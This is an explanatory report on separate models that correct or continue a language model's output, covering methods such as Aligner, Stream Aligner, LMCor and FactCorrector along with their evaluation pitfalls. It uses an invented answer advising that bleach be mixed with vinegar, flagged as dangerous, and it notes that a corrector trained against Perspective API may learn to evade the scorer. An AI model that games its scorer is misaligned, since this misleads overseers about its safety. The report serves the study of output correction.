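# Separate models that correct or continue a language model's output

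## What it means for a second model to intervene in an answer

An intervention model is a separate model, or a separately trained module, that changes or continues the text another language model is writing. It may rewrite a complete answer, replace single sentences as the answer is being written, supply a few words, or steer the text away from something dangerous. Research papers call the other model the base, upstream or generator model; this report uses "main model" for all three.

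Developers turn to a second model when changing the main one is impractical. The company that owns the main model may not release its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), retraining may cost too much, or retraining may fix one fault and cause others. The idea is older than chatbots. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, by Pan, Saxon and colleagues, traces it to machine translation, where researchers trained "post-editing" models to repair a translation system's output.

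### Why early mistakes matter

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the prefix, meaning the question and the part of the answer already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. With $q$ for the question and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, the probability of a whole answer is

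$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid q, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, and nothing in the loop goes back to change one.

Suppose someone asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles, and the main model writes this invented answer:

The following example answer contains two errors that a second model should correct, and one is dangerous: "Household bleach kills mould on tiles. Its active ingredient is hydrogen peroxide. For a stronger cleaner, mix it with vinegar. Leave it on for ten minutes, then rinse." The active ingredient in household bleach is usually sodium hypochlorite, and mixing it with vinegar releases toxic chlorine gas.

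The second sentence is factually wrong, since ordinary household bleach contains sodium hypochlorite, a chlorine compound. The third is dangerous, because mixing bleach and acid releases chlorine gas. The error plausibly makes the dangerous sentence more likely, because little in a text that describes bleach as free of chlorine compounds would prompt the usual warning about acids.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this pattern in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often committed to a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims. Yet ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Many of the mistakes therefore came from continuing after a wrong answer rather than from missing knowledge.

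Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how a fabricated claim affects the next claim in long factual answers. It made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be fabricated in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion parameters. After a sound claim, 29% of the larger model's claims were unsupported, against 74% of the smallest model's. The smallest model's ratio could not exceed 1.35 because its rate was already 74%, so the larger model's higher ratio is partly due to its lower starting rate. But the increase in percentage points was also greater in the larger model, at about 21 against about 6.

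For models that reason at length before answering, the evidence is mixed. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems, kept the first 15% of each, and had the same model finish from there. On problems the models could sometimes solve, accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when they started from scratch, though the paper used only ten such beginnings per model. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) kept between 10% and 90% of a wrong solution on 131 other problems, and accuracy dropped as the kept part grew.

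By contrast, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps and invented facts into reasoning that had been going well. Most of their nine models recovered almost every time, often after writing "Wait", although early insertions did more harm and recovery made the reasoning longer. The experiments differ in two ways, because here the errors came from outside the model and every model had already solved the problems. Recovering from an inserted mistake on a manageable problem is probably easier than recovering from one's own mistake on a hard problem, and an intervention model mostly faces the harder case.

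A diffusion language model fills in tokens across the whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *BackPlay* (2026) adds to such a model a small trained part that marks visible tokens to be redone, so mistakes can be corrected.

### When it acts, what it changes, who writes next

One of the three choices that describe any intervention system is when it acts. It can act once the answer is finished, after every sentence, or only when a trigger (a rule or learned signal) fires. *Nudging* (2024) has a small model trained to follow instructions insert a word whenever the probability of the main model's most likely next token falls below a set threshold. On the bleach answer, such a trigger might well fire just before "hydrogen peroxide", where several chemical names are plausible, but not during the vinegar sentence if the main model gave each token there a high probability.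 A trigger trained to detect danger would likely fire during the vinegar sentence instead.

The designer also chooses how much text to change: a token, a sentence, a step in a chain of reasoning, or the whole answer. Small units allow early repair, but the second model must then evaluate a fragment whose meaning may not be clear yet. A corrector (an intervention model that reads a text and writes an improved version) that receives the whole answer can connect the peroxide slip with the vinegar advice. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, and Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained correctors that work on whole answers.

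After a mid-answer correction, either the main model resumes from the repaired prefix or the second model keeps writing. In a takeover, the second model writes the next words or steps itself and may then return control. A chat product does the same with an entire reply when it passes a risky conversation to a different model. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried both arrangements in *Stream Aligner*, using a small model that corrects sentence by sentence. On mathematics problems, letting the small model finish the answer brought gains after fewer corrections than returning control to the main model. With more rounds of correction, the results became similar, but letting the small model finish used more computation.

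Either model may also roll back an answer, which means deleting the latest part and continuing from before it. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a geometry solution in which the model wrongly assumed that certain points lay on one circle and then kept rationalising the assumption. Cutting the text off just before the assumption and prompting for a new derivation led the model to a different line of reasoning. Rollback is awkward once a user has read the deleted words, so *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) has a small model write the opening and a larger one repair a bad opening with a short bridging sentence before giving the right answer.

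Applied to the bleach answer, the options look like this:

| Intervention | When it acts | What it changes | Who writes next | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the finished answer | After "rinse" | The whole answer | Nobody | The new version names sodium hypochlorite and warns against vinegar |
| Correct each sentence | After every full stop | The newest sentence | Main model | Sentence one stays and sentence two changes; the vinegar advice may never appear |
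| Supply a few words | Before "hydrogen", when confidence drops | The next tokens | Main model, after a short takeover | The chemical is right; later sentences may still go wrong |
| Redirect unsafe text | At "mix it with" | The rest of the answer | Intervention model | "…nothing else, because acids release chlorine gas"; the peroxide slip remains |
| Roll back a step | After the vinegar sentence | Sentences two and three, deleted | Either model | Writing restarts from the sound first sentence |

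Pan and colleagues sort the wider field by when correction happens. Training-time correction changes the main model before anyone uses it, generation-time correction guides the text as the model writes it, and post-hoc correction revises a finished output. They also distinguish a critic, which produces feedback, from a refine model, which uses that feedback to revise the output. Many intervention models do both jobs at once, writing a revised sentence without stating what was wrong. This saves a step, but if the revision makes the text worse, there is no explanation to inspect.

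### Filters, rerankers and advisers

Several common arrangements also run a second model alongside the main one without letting it change the text. A filter, for example, only passes or blocks an answer. Guard models, which judge whether a text is harmful but do not rewrite it, often serve as filters. A filter that caught the vinegar sentence would withhold the sound advice along with it, and could not supply the name of the right chemical. If a guard model's verdict starts a rewrite instead of a block, the guard model acts as the trigger of an intervention system.

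A reranker picks among finished answers. In what Pan and colleagues call generate-then-rank, the main model writes many candidates, a critic scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. If every candidate recommends vinegar, the chosen answer does too. Critics can also choose among candidate next steps before the answer is finished, which catches errors sooner, but the main model still writes all the candidates.

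Before the main model begins its answer, an adviser model adds a hint to the prompt, such as "warn about mixing cleaning products." The main model may or may not follow it.

### Further training, and a module on the border

The remaining related approach is to train the main model further. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make target answers $y$ more probable given prompts $x$, by minimising $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Correctors usually learn the same way, but their input is the question and a flawed answer, and their target is the improved answer.

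Other methods learn from comparisons. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with the better one labelled. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and is updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from a reward model trained to predict people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

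Training need not touch all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A.$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin the matrices are, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In ordinary use the addition is always applied, so it affects every answer, including those that needed no repair.

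Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, put a switch on it. Their system, for models that handle images as well as text, multiplies the LoRA term by a gate $g_t$ that is 0 or 1 at each token:

$$W^{(g_t)} = W + g_t \, \frac{\alpha}{r} B A.$$

A small classifier reads the main model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token, and estimates the risk that the text is about to turn unsafe. Each time the estimate passes a threshold, the gate opens for a fixed number of tokens, and the count restarts if the gate is already open. The gate takes effect one token late because the main model has already computed the current token's probabilities by the time the estimate arrives. While the gate is closed, each next token comes from exactly the distribution that the main model would give on its own for that prefix.

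SafeRI counts as an intervention model because its developers trained the module separately, a trigger activates it partway through an answer, and closing the gate returns generation to the original model. It is not a second model in the everyday sense, since its LoRA weights cannot generate text without the frozen network. Leaving the same weights on for every token would amount to further training of the main model. The distinction matters to Ma and colleagues because, they argue, always-on safety training disturbs answers that were already safe and leads to needless refusals.

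*Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, 2026) describes an even more borderline case, a small module that reads the main model's last hidden state and adjusts the score of every candidate next token, without a trigger. It narrowly qualifies because it changes the main model's output scores and not its inner computation. On a 60-question exam, the main model got 7 answers right alone, 32 with the module and 50 with an always-on LoRA. But the LoRA lowered scores on three tests of other abilities by 17 to 75 percentage points, while the module didn't lower them at all. These results illustrate the trade-off better than they measure it, because all 60 exam questions were in the training data and one of the other tests had only eight questions.

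### Win rates and the judges behind them

Mathematics answers can be marked right or wrong, but helpfulness is a matter of judgment, so researchers often have a judge model compare two answers to the same prompt. They report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the new answer. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses 805 instructions and averages the judge's probability of preferring the tested model, so a model compared with itself scores 50%. Lou and colleagues appear to use a different scale, on which break-even is zero.

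Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be detailed instead of concise. To correct for this, they fit a regression that separates the model's effect from those of length and instruction difficulty, then predict the win rate with the length difference set to zero. The same prompt change raised this length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The bias matters when evaluating correctors because corrections often add words. A warning about chlorine gas makes the bleach answer both better and longer, and both changes tend to raise its raw win rate.

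Length still biases newer judge models. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judge models compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, but 57% when all summaries had to meet a fixed length budget. Swapping the order of two summaries of controlled length reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Length bias also varies by judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured padded answers while a Claude model leaned slightly against them, so whether a wordy corrector appears to help can depend on the choice of judge.

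## Correcting a finished answer

The simplest time for a second model to act is after the main model has finished its answer, when this corrector can rewrite the whole answer before the user sees it. Self-Correct, LMCor and Aligner established this approach between 2022 and 2024. Their tests used main models such as GPT-3, PaLM, Llama 2 and the original GPT-4, all of which newer models have superseded. The scores are therefore out of date, but how the systems work and fail still applies to the correctors of 2025 and 2026.

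### How Self-Correct trains a corrector

In Self-Correct, Welleck and colleagues treat the two models as one system. For a question $x$, a draft $y_0$ and a final answer $y$, the probability of the final answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0} p_0(y_0 \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid y_0, x).$$

Here $p_0$ is the main model and $p_\theta$ is the corrector. Training changes only the corrector's weights, $\theta$. The sum covers every draft that the main model could have written, since many drafts can lead to the same final answer. The sum has too many terms to compute, so in practice the main model writes one draft and the corrector rewrites it. The corrector can then rewrite its own output in the same way.

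Such a corrector needs correction pairs, meaning training examples that join a flawed text to an improved version. Welleck and colleagues had no ready-made collection, so their training loop produces the pairs itself. It needs only a value function $v(y)$, a rule that scores an answer. For arithmetic problems, where the model writes a short Python program, the score is 1 if the program gives the right answer and 0 if not. The loop runs as follows:

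1. The main model writes several drafts for each training question. Each draft goes into a pool with its score.
2. For each question, the algorithm pairs every draft with every higher-scoring one.
3. For a given flawed draft $y$, it picks an improved version $y'$ with probability proportional to $\exp\big(\alpha\,[v(y') - v(y)] + \beta\, s(y, y')\big)$, where $s$ measures how similar the two texts are. Raising $\alpha$ favours big improvements, and raising $\beta$ favours small edits.
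4. The corrector trains on the chosen pairs by minimising $-\log p_\theta(y' \mid y, x)$.
5. The current corrector rewrites drafts from the pool. Its outputs get scores and join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

The preference for similar wording is meant to teach the corrector to repair a draft instead of writing a new one. In one test problem, a woman grooms two dogs for 20 minutes each per day, and the task is to find how many hours she spends over 30 days. The draft program multiplied correctly but left the result in minutes. The corrector kept the multiplication lines and added a division by 60.

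Welleck and colleagues also removed parts of the loop to see what each contributed. On a mixture of four arithmetic datasets, the full method reached 78.2% accuracy when it corrected only wrong answers. Training on pairs regardless of which draft scored higher cut this to 62.4%. Choosing evenly among the improving pairs, without favouring large gains or similar wording, lowered the full method's accuracy by only one point. Removing the fifth step lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 24% to 17.6%, so the corrector evidently benefited from examples that the main model had not produced by itself.

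Some of the gain may have come from extra training rather than from correction. In the arithmetic tests, the corrector started as a copy of the main model, a version of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. It was given both the problem and the draft, and it trained on correct programs that the loop had produced. It could therefore have learned to solve some problems without much help from the draft.

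In the second set of tests, the model had to write a sentence containing certain words. Given "table", "paper" and "read", GPT-2 wrote about a man reading a book on a table, and the corrector added that he was writing on a piece of paper. On the CommonGen benchmark, up to three corrections raised the share of required words included from 91.4% to 94.6%. On E2E, where the model must turn a list of facts about a restaurant into prose, the share rose from 91.5% to 98.8%. Human raters found the E2E descriptions about as fluent as before correction. A program can check for missing words without an ideal sentence to compare against, so the system could stop correcting as soon as every word was present.

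To test correction of toxic text, Welleck and colleagues gave 10,000 inoffensive openings to GPT-2 and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% to 2.6% after correction. The text stayed nearly as fluent, with slightly less variety. The same automatic scorer, Perspective API, supplied both the training scores and the test results, so the corrector may partly have learned to write toxic text that the scorer misses. The corrector can also change the meaning of the text. In one published example, it replaced a quoted insult about a presidential administration with a quoted remark about a trade agreement.

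### Repair rate and damage rate

A corrector's repair rate is the share of wrong answers that it makes right, and its damage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Welleck and colleagues do not state these rates, but their arithmetic results are enough to work them out, because they had the corrector rewrite every answer in one run and only the wrong answers in another.

Let $a$ be the share of answers that the main model gets right alone, $r$ the repair rate and $d$ the damage rate. The two accuracies are

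$$A_{\text{wrong only}} = a + (1-a)\,r, \qquad A_{\text{all}} = a\,(1-d) + (1-a)\,r.$$

The first equation gives the repair rate, and subtracting the second from the first gives the damage rate:

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{wrong only}} - a}{1-a}, \qquad d = \frac{A_{\text{wrong only}} - A_{\text{all}}}{a}.$$

On the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the main model got 8.57% right alone. Accuracy was 21.26% with every answer corrected and 24.22% with only the wrong ones corrected. The repair rate is therefore $(24.22 - 8.57)/91.43$, or about 17%, and the damage rate is $(24.22 - 21.26)/8.57$, or about 35%. The subtraction is fair because both runs allowed one correction and always took the most likely next token, so a given draft should receive the same rewrite each time. The easier datasets allow the same calculation:

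| Test | Main model alone | Every answer corrected | Only wrong answers corrected | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (simple word problems) | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98% | 1% |
| Four arithmetic datasets | 49.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% | 57% | 10% |
| GSM8K | 8.6% | 21.3% | 24.2% | 17% | 35% |

On harder problems, correctors fix wrong answers less often and turn right answers into wrong ones more often. A plausible reason is that a corrector that cannot solve a problem has little chance of fixing a wrong solution and also has trouble recognising a right one.

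Out of 1,000 GSM8K problems, the corrector would fix about 157 of the 914 wrong answers and spoil about 30 of the 86 right ones. Accuracy more than doubled even though the corrector spoiled a third of the right answers, because there were so few of them. At the same rates, rewriting every answer would lower the score of any main model that started with more than about a third of its answers right. The rates would change somewhat with a better main model, since it makes different mistakes.

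The 24.22% figure also depends on an answer key to identify the wrong answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have. In another experiment, on the mixture of four arithmetic datasets, Welleck and colleagues had GPT-3 comment on each draft before the corrector rewrote it. Without comments, correcting every draft scored 5.5 points below correcting only the wrong ones. With comments, the gap was 0.6 points. But GPT-3 had access to the correct solution when it wrote the comments, and its comment on a correct draft was simply "Correct", so this result is close to the best that a substitute for the answer key could achieve. It suggests that most of the loss from correcting every draft comes from having no way to tell which drafts are already right.

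### Aligner's objective

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, even during training. Ji and colleagues built Aligner to make answers to these questions more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained it on questions paired with an original answer and a revision written by people or by a stronger model. They made versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and used each one, without further training, to correct answers from 11 different main models.

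If $y_o$ is the original answer and $y_c$ the corrected one, Aligner, written $\mu_\phi$, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big],$$

where the expectation is an average over the training examples. This is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss for a corrector. Ji and colleagues connect it to the performance of the two models together. The combined system, $\pi'$, could reach $y_c$ from any draft $y_k$ that the main model $\pi_\theta$ might write:

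$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_k \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_k, x)\, \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x) \;\ge\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\, \pi_\theta(y_o \mid x).$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side is one term of the sum, and no term can be negative. Taking the negative logarithm reverses it:

$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \;\le\; -\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_o \mid x).$$

The left side is the loss of the combined system. The last term on the right depends only on the main model, so training Aligner cannot change it. Reducing Aligner's own loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the combined loss, and this requires no access to the main model's weights.

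The upper bound can be very high, though. If the original answer has 100 tokens and the main model gave each a probability of one half, the last term is about 69. The combined loss could be anywhere below the bound, so lowering the bound slightly may not lower the loss. The gap between them may be even wider when Aligner is used with a main model that did not write the training answers, since that model might give them a tiny probability. The bound makes the objective reasonable to train on, but only testing the corrections can show whether they are good.

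### What Aligner's average gains measure

Ji and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Aligner improved helpfulness by an average of 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results section. Both figures are averages over the same 11 main models, but they come from different test sets. The higher figure is the mean of 82.5% on emotional conversations, where the judges looked for empathy, and 55.2% on dialogues to summarise. The lower figure is the mean of 27.6% on BeaverTails and 16.1% on HarmfulQA, two sets of mostly dangerous or sensitive questions. The average gain in harmlessness, 23.8%, also comes from those two sets.

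The percentages do not mean that answers became 68.9% more helpful. The appendix defines the measure as

$$\omega = \frac{N_w - N_l}{N_w + N_l + N_e} \times 100\%,$$

where $N_w$, $N_l$ and $N_e$ count the comparisons in which the corrected answer won, lost or tied. Zero is break-even. If there were no ties, a figure of 21.9% would mean that the corrected answer won 61% of comparisons, and 68.9% would mean that it won 84%.

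The lower of the two averages is probably the better guide to Aligner's effect on ordinary helpfulness, because a corrector can gain on the empathy measure by adding a sympathetic sentence to a brisk reply. Ji and colleagues also prepared 4,300 training prompts from the same collection of emotional conversations, which may have given Aligner an advantage there. Even the lower average includes some losses. On HarmfulQA, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner made answers less helpful on balance for three of the 11 main models. Honesty improved by an average of only 4.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and fell slightly for GPT-4.

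GPT-4 was the main judge, and it may have favoured longer answers. Corrected answers were about 60% longer than GPT-4's originals and more than three times as long as Claude 2's. But they were about a quarter shorter than the originals from the three Llama 2 models, and Aligner made big gains on the empathy and summary sets with those models too, so length cannot explain all the gains. In a blind check, human judges gave Aligner scores close to those GPT-4 gave it. For example, they put the smallest Aligner's helpfulness gain over GPT-4's original answers at 14.0%, and GPT-4 put it at 12.5%. However, people may favour longer answers too. GPT-4 may also have been biased towards its own style, since it wrote some of the revisions used to train Aligner.

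### Where Aligner settles how much to rewrite

Aligner sometimes copies an answer almost word for word and sometimes replaces most of it. Ji and colleagues looked for where in the network this is determined. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the model's hidden state. The researchers recorded the hidden states while Aligner processed the original answer as its output, and again while it processed its own correction. They extracted one direction from the differences between the two sets, a vector that points from copying towards correcting.

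Ji and colleagues then measured how strongly each layer's state pointed in this direction during the first 20 tokens of a new answer. They published the measurements for two cases, a heavy rewrite and a near copy. The measurements differed mainly in the early layers. They conclude that the early layers evaluate the quality of the original and set the amount of correction, while the middle and late layers carry it out.

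A second experiment changed the hidden states directly. Adding more of the vector made Aligner edit more, and subtracting it brought the output closer to a copy. The average amount of editing rose almost linearly with the amount added ($R^2$ of about 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is good evidence that the network has something like an internal dial for how much it rewrites. The evidence that the dial sits in the early layers is weaker, because it comes from the layer measurements and the steering experiment did not compare groups of layers. If the finding holds, a developer could make a corrector more cautious without retraining it, though it would then fix fewer errors as well as introduce fewer.

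### Merging several drafts

A corrector can use several drafts. Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, built LMCor, which reads the task's input and five drafts and writes one answer that can combine parts of them. In their illustration, the corrector takes the right form of one phrase from one draft and a second phrase from another, and puts both into the final sentence. It can also write something that appears in none of the drafts, which a reranker cannot do.

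The corrector, LMCor, was a T5 model with 250 million parameters. In most tests the drafts came from PaLM with 62 billion parameters, prompted with a few examples. For translation they came from XGLM with 2.9 billion. LMCor learned from each task's own training data, with the reference answer as the target. Vernikos and colleagues also trained the same T5 model to do each task directly, without drafts. This comparison separates the benefit of the drafts from the benefit of the training data.

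| Task and measure | Main model alone | Small model alone | Corrector, one draft | Corrector, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Describing restaurants (ROUGE-2) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| Summarising news in one sentence (ROUGE-2) | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| Translating English to German (BLEU) | 17.3 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |

Higher scores are better in all four rows. F0.5 combines the share of edits that were correct with the share of errors that were found, and gives more weight to the first. ROUGE-2 and BLEU measure how much wording an output shares with a reference text.

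LMCor scored higher than the main model alone on every task, by up to ten points. It scored higher than the small model alone by about three points on grammar, two on translation and almost nothing on restaurant descriptions, and slightly lower on summaries. So the drafts helped with grammar and translation, but nearly all of the improvement on the other two tasks came from training a small model on the right data. Vernikos and colleagues suspect that poor drafts acted as noise in the summary test. A corrector they trained on drafts from Pegasus, a specialised summariser, performed about as well as Pegasus itself.

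Using five drafts instead of one added nothing on grammar and less than a point on each of the other tasks. The extra drafts helped more when the corrector was used with a different model from the one it was trained on. A corrector trained on drafts from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM usually did better with several drafts when correcting other sizes of PaLM, although the corrector did not improve on the largest. The researchers suggest that varied drafts keep the corrector from relying on patterns specific to one model.

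LMCor also made the choice of prompt examples less important. Across three different sets of examples, PaLM's grammar score ranged from 56.2 to 59.9 before correction and from 62.3 to 62.9 after it. The range may have narrowed because the corrector repaired the worse drafts, or because it gave them little weight and worked from the original sentence.

### Newer correctors try to leave good text alone

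Several designs from 2025 and 2026 add a step to find errors before rewriting an answer. One reason is to protect the accurate parts, which *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) says earlier systems often corrupt by rewriting the whole answer. Its own system, FINCH-ZK, compares the answer with other sampled answers to find contradictions. A model then repairs only the flagged blocks of text, using a summary of each error and the evidence against it. But FINCH-ZK afterwards runs a second pass over the complete answer to make it coherent, and this could still change something that was right.

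*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) places a router in front of the correctors. The router classifies a finished answer as harmless or as one of six types of harm, such as social bias, profanity or violence. A harmless answer goes to the user unchanged, and a harmful one goes to a corrector trained for that type of harm. To cover a new type, a developer trains a corrector for it and briefly retrains the router.

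All of these parts are activated LoRAs, a type of LoRA addition to the main model. As a model reads text, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. An ordinary LoRA changes those results, so the model must reread the conversation each time it switches to the router or a corrector. An activated LoRA takes effect only after a special sequence of tokens at the end of the draft, so the stored results remain valid. In a test with five-turn conversations, the wait for the first corrected token increased as the conversation grew with ordinary LoRA but stayed constant with activated LoRA. However, the additions work only with the model they were trained for, whereas Aligner and LMCor need only the main model's text.

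The router performed well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and false detections) above 80%, even in the version with 2 billion parameters. The correctors were less impressive, as judge models preferred their rewrites about as often as those of the same Granite models given only a prompt. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the system handles only one harm per answer. If the answer about cleaning tiles contained both a slur and the vinegar advice, the router would have to choose between them. The tests compared rewrites with answers from the unsafe half of each dataset, so they are little help in judging how much the system damages safe answers that the router misclassifies.

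### Correcting factual errors

A system that corrects facts can look for evidence, which gives it an advantage over one that corrects for helpfulness. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into "atoms", short statements that each make one claim, and searches for passages about each atom. A smaller model or a language model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages support or contradict one another. The system combines these estimates in a probability model to compute how likely each claim is to be true. It labels a claim true if the probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5.

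A second model then receives the original answer, the false and unverified claims, and the relevant passages, and writes a new version. It works from a prompt, without special training. The system measures the new version's factual precision, which is the fraction of its claims that are supported. If precision rose, the new version replaces the old one and the process can repeat. If not, the system keeps the old version and stops.

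This rule stops a rewrite that adds more falsehood than truth from reaching the user, but it does not prevent the loss of useful content. An answer with six supported claims and four unsupported ones has a precision of 60%, and deleting everything except one supported claim would raise this to 100%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore also measure how many supported claims remain. They report that FactCorrector improved precision more reliably than two earlier correctors that also use retrieved evidence. However, the same tool selected the claims to correct and graded the final answers, so a false claim that it rates as true would pass both checks.

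Microsoft has put a corrector of this type into Azure AI Content Safety, a service for developers who build on language models. It announced a preview on 24 September 2024 in a blog post titled *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*. The developer supplies source documents, and a detector marks the parts of the answer that these do not support. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the main model writes that the latest product is "SuperWidget v2.1", the source names version 2.2, and the feature changes the number. According to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new tool to detect and correct hallucinated content*, the service sends the unsupported sentence back to a generative model with the source document, and the model rewrites it. If nothing in the document relates to the sentence, the service may remove it. Microsoft's corrector is thus a detector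 that triggers a prompted rewrite, unlike Aligner, which is a model trained on correction pairs.

Vectara, which sells systems for answering questions from documents, launched its Hallucination Corrector in May 2025. According to Vectara's *Hallucination correction*, the tool takes a summary and its sources and returns a version with the fewest changes needed, plus a reason for each change. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a product can send the corrected text straight to users or show the original with the correction as an option. The second approach lets readers reject a bad edit, and the explanations make this easier than with a corrector like Aligner, which returns only new text.

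Both products check an answer against documents, so neither can correct errors in the documents themselves. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* describes the benefit as better alignment with the source material. If the source wrongly stated that household bleach contains hydrogen peroxide, a corrector of this kind would leave that mistake in an answer, and might introduce it into an answer that named the right chemical. A corrector that relies on general knowledge instead can wrongly change an answer that matches its source. VentureBeat's *Beyond detection* gives the hypothetical case of a science fiction novel with a red sky, which a rigid corrector might change to blue.

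*Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* reports Vectara's tests of an earlier correction model. The corrector improved summaries most when the main model made many unsupported claims. Summaries by GPT models, which were already mostly faithful, changed little. The corrector struggled when an answer needed extensive changes. In one case, the source was a single sentence listing the director, writer and cast of the film *Easy A*, but the main model had invented a plot in which a student looks for love on a dating website after a break-up. The corrector deleted the break-up but kept the dating website. Vectara attributes such failures to the aim of making minimal changes, which left the corrector poorly prepared to delete or add long passages.

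*HCMBench* describes an open-source toolkit that Vectara released for comparing correctors. The toolkit includes an "identity" corrector, which returns every answer unchanged, as a baseline. Both current versions of Vectara's corrector beat this baseline by a wide margin on a majority vote of three factuality measures. The toolkit also uses ROUGE, which measures word overlap, to check that the corrected text stays close to the original. This check can catch needless rewriting, but it doesn't show whether an edit fixed an error or introduced one, because changing a correct date to a wrong one alters no more words than the reverse.

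## Correcting each sentence as it is written

A corrector that runs only on the finished answer must fix an early mistake and everything that depends on it. If the main model miscalculates in its first sentence and bases the next nine on the result, the corrector must change all ten. A corrector that runs after each sentence can replace that sentence in the prefix before the main model continues. The main model then generates its next tokens from the corrected text, as if it had written that text itself.

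The main model builds on each corrected sentence, so one good repair can make several later sentences right, but a bad one can lead to further errors. If a corrector has a 2% chance of introducing an error into each correct sentence, independently of the others, it will introduce at least one error into about 18% of answers made up of ten correct sentences.

### Stream Aligner's loop

Lou and colleagues built Stream Aligner as a sentence-level version of Aligner. Write $q$ for the question and $a_{t-1}$ for the answer after $t-1$ sentences, which starts empty. Each round goes as follows:

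1. The main model drafts one sentence, $d_t$, from $q$ and $a_{t-1}$.
2. The corrector reads the question, the answer so far and the draft, then writes its own version, $c_t$. It copies a good sentence and rewrites a poor one.
3. The software throws the draft away and appends the corrector's version, so $a_t = a_{t-1} + c_t$.
4. The loop returns to step 1, unless $c_t$ is empty or the answer has reached its maximum length.

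The corrector learns by minimising $-\log \mu_\phi(c_t \mid q, a_{t-1}, d_t)$, which is Aligner's loss with a single sentence as the target. Like Aligner, it needs only the main model's text.

In an invented example, a train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, and a passenger then walks for 20 minutes. When does the passenger arrive?

| Round | Main model's draft | Corrector's version |
|---|---|---|
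| 1 | The train takes 85 minutes, which is 1 hour 15 minutes. | The train takes 85 minutes, which is 1 hour 25 minutes. |
| 2 | It leaves at 9:40, so it arrives at 11:05. | Copied |
| 3 | After a 20-minute walk, the passenger arrives at 11:25. | Copied |

Without the first correction, the main model would probably have written 10:55 in the second sentence and 11:15 in the third. The corrector changed one number, and the main model calculated the later times correctly from it. If the corrector had missed the error, the wrong times in the later sentences would have been harder to catch, because each would have followed correctly from the one before.

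In an example that Lou and colleagues published, the main model misstated the rule that links the roots of a quadratic equation to its coefficients. The corrector corrected the rule, and the solution reached the right answer, 154, instead of the 10 that the main model had reached alone.

### Results by number of rounds

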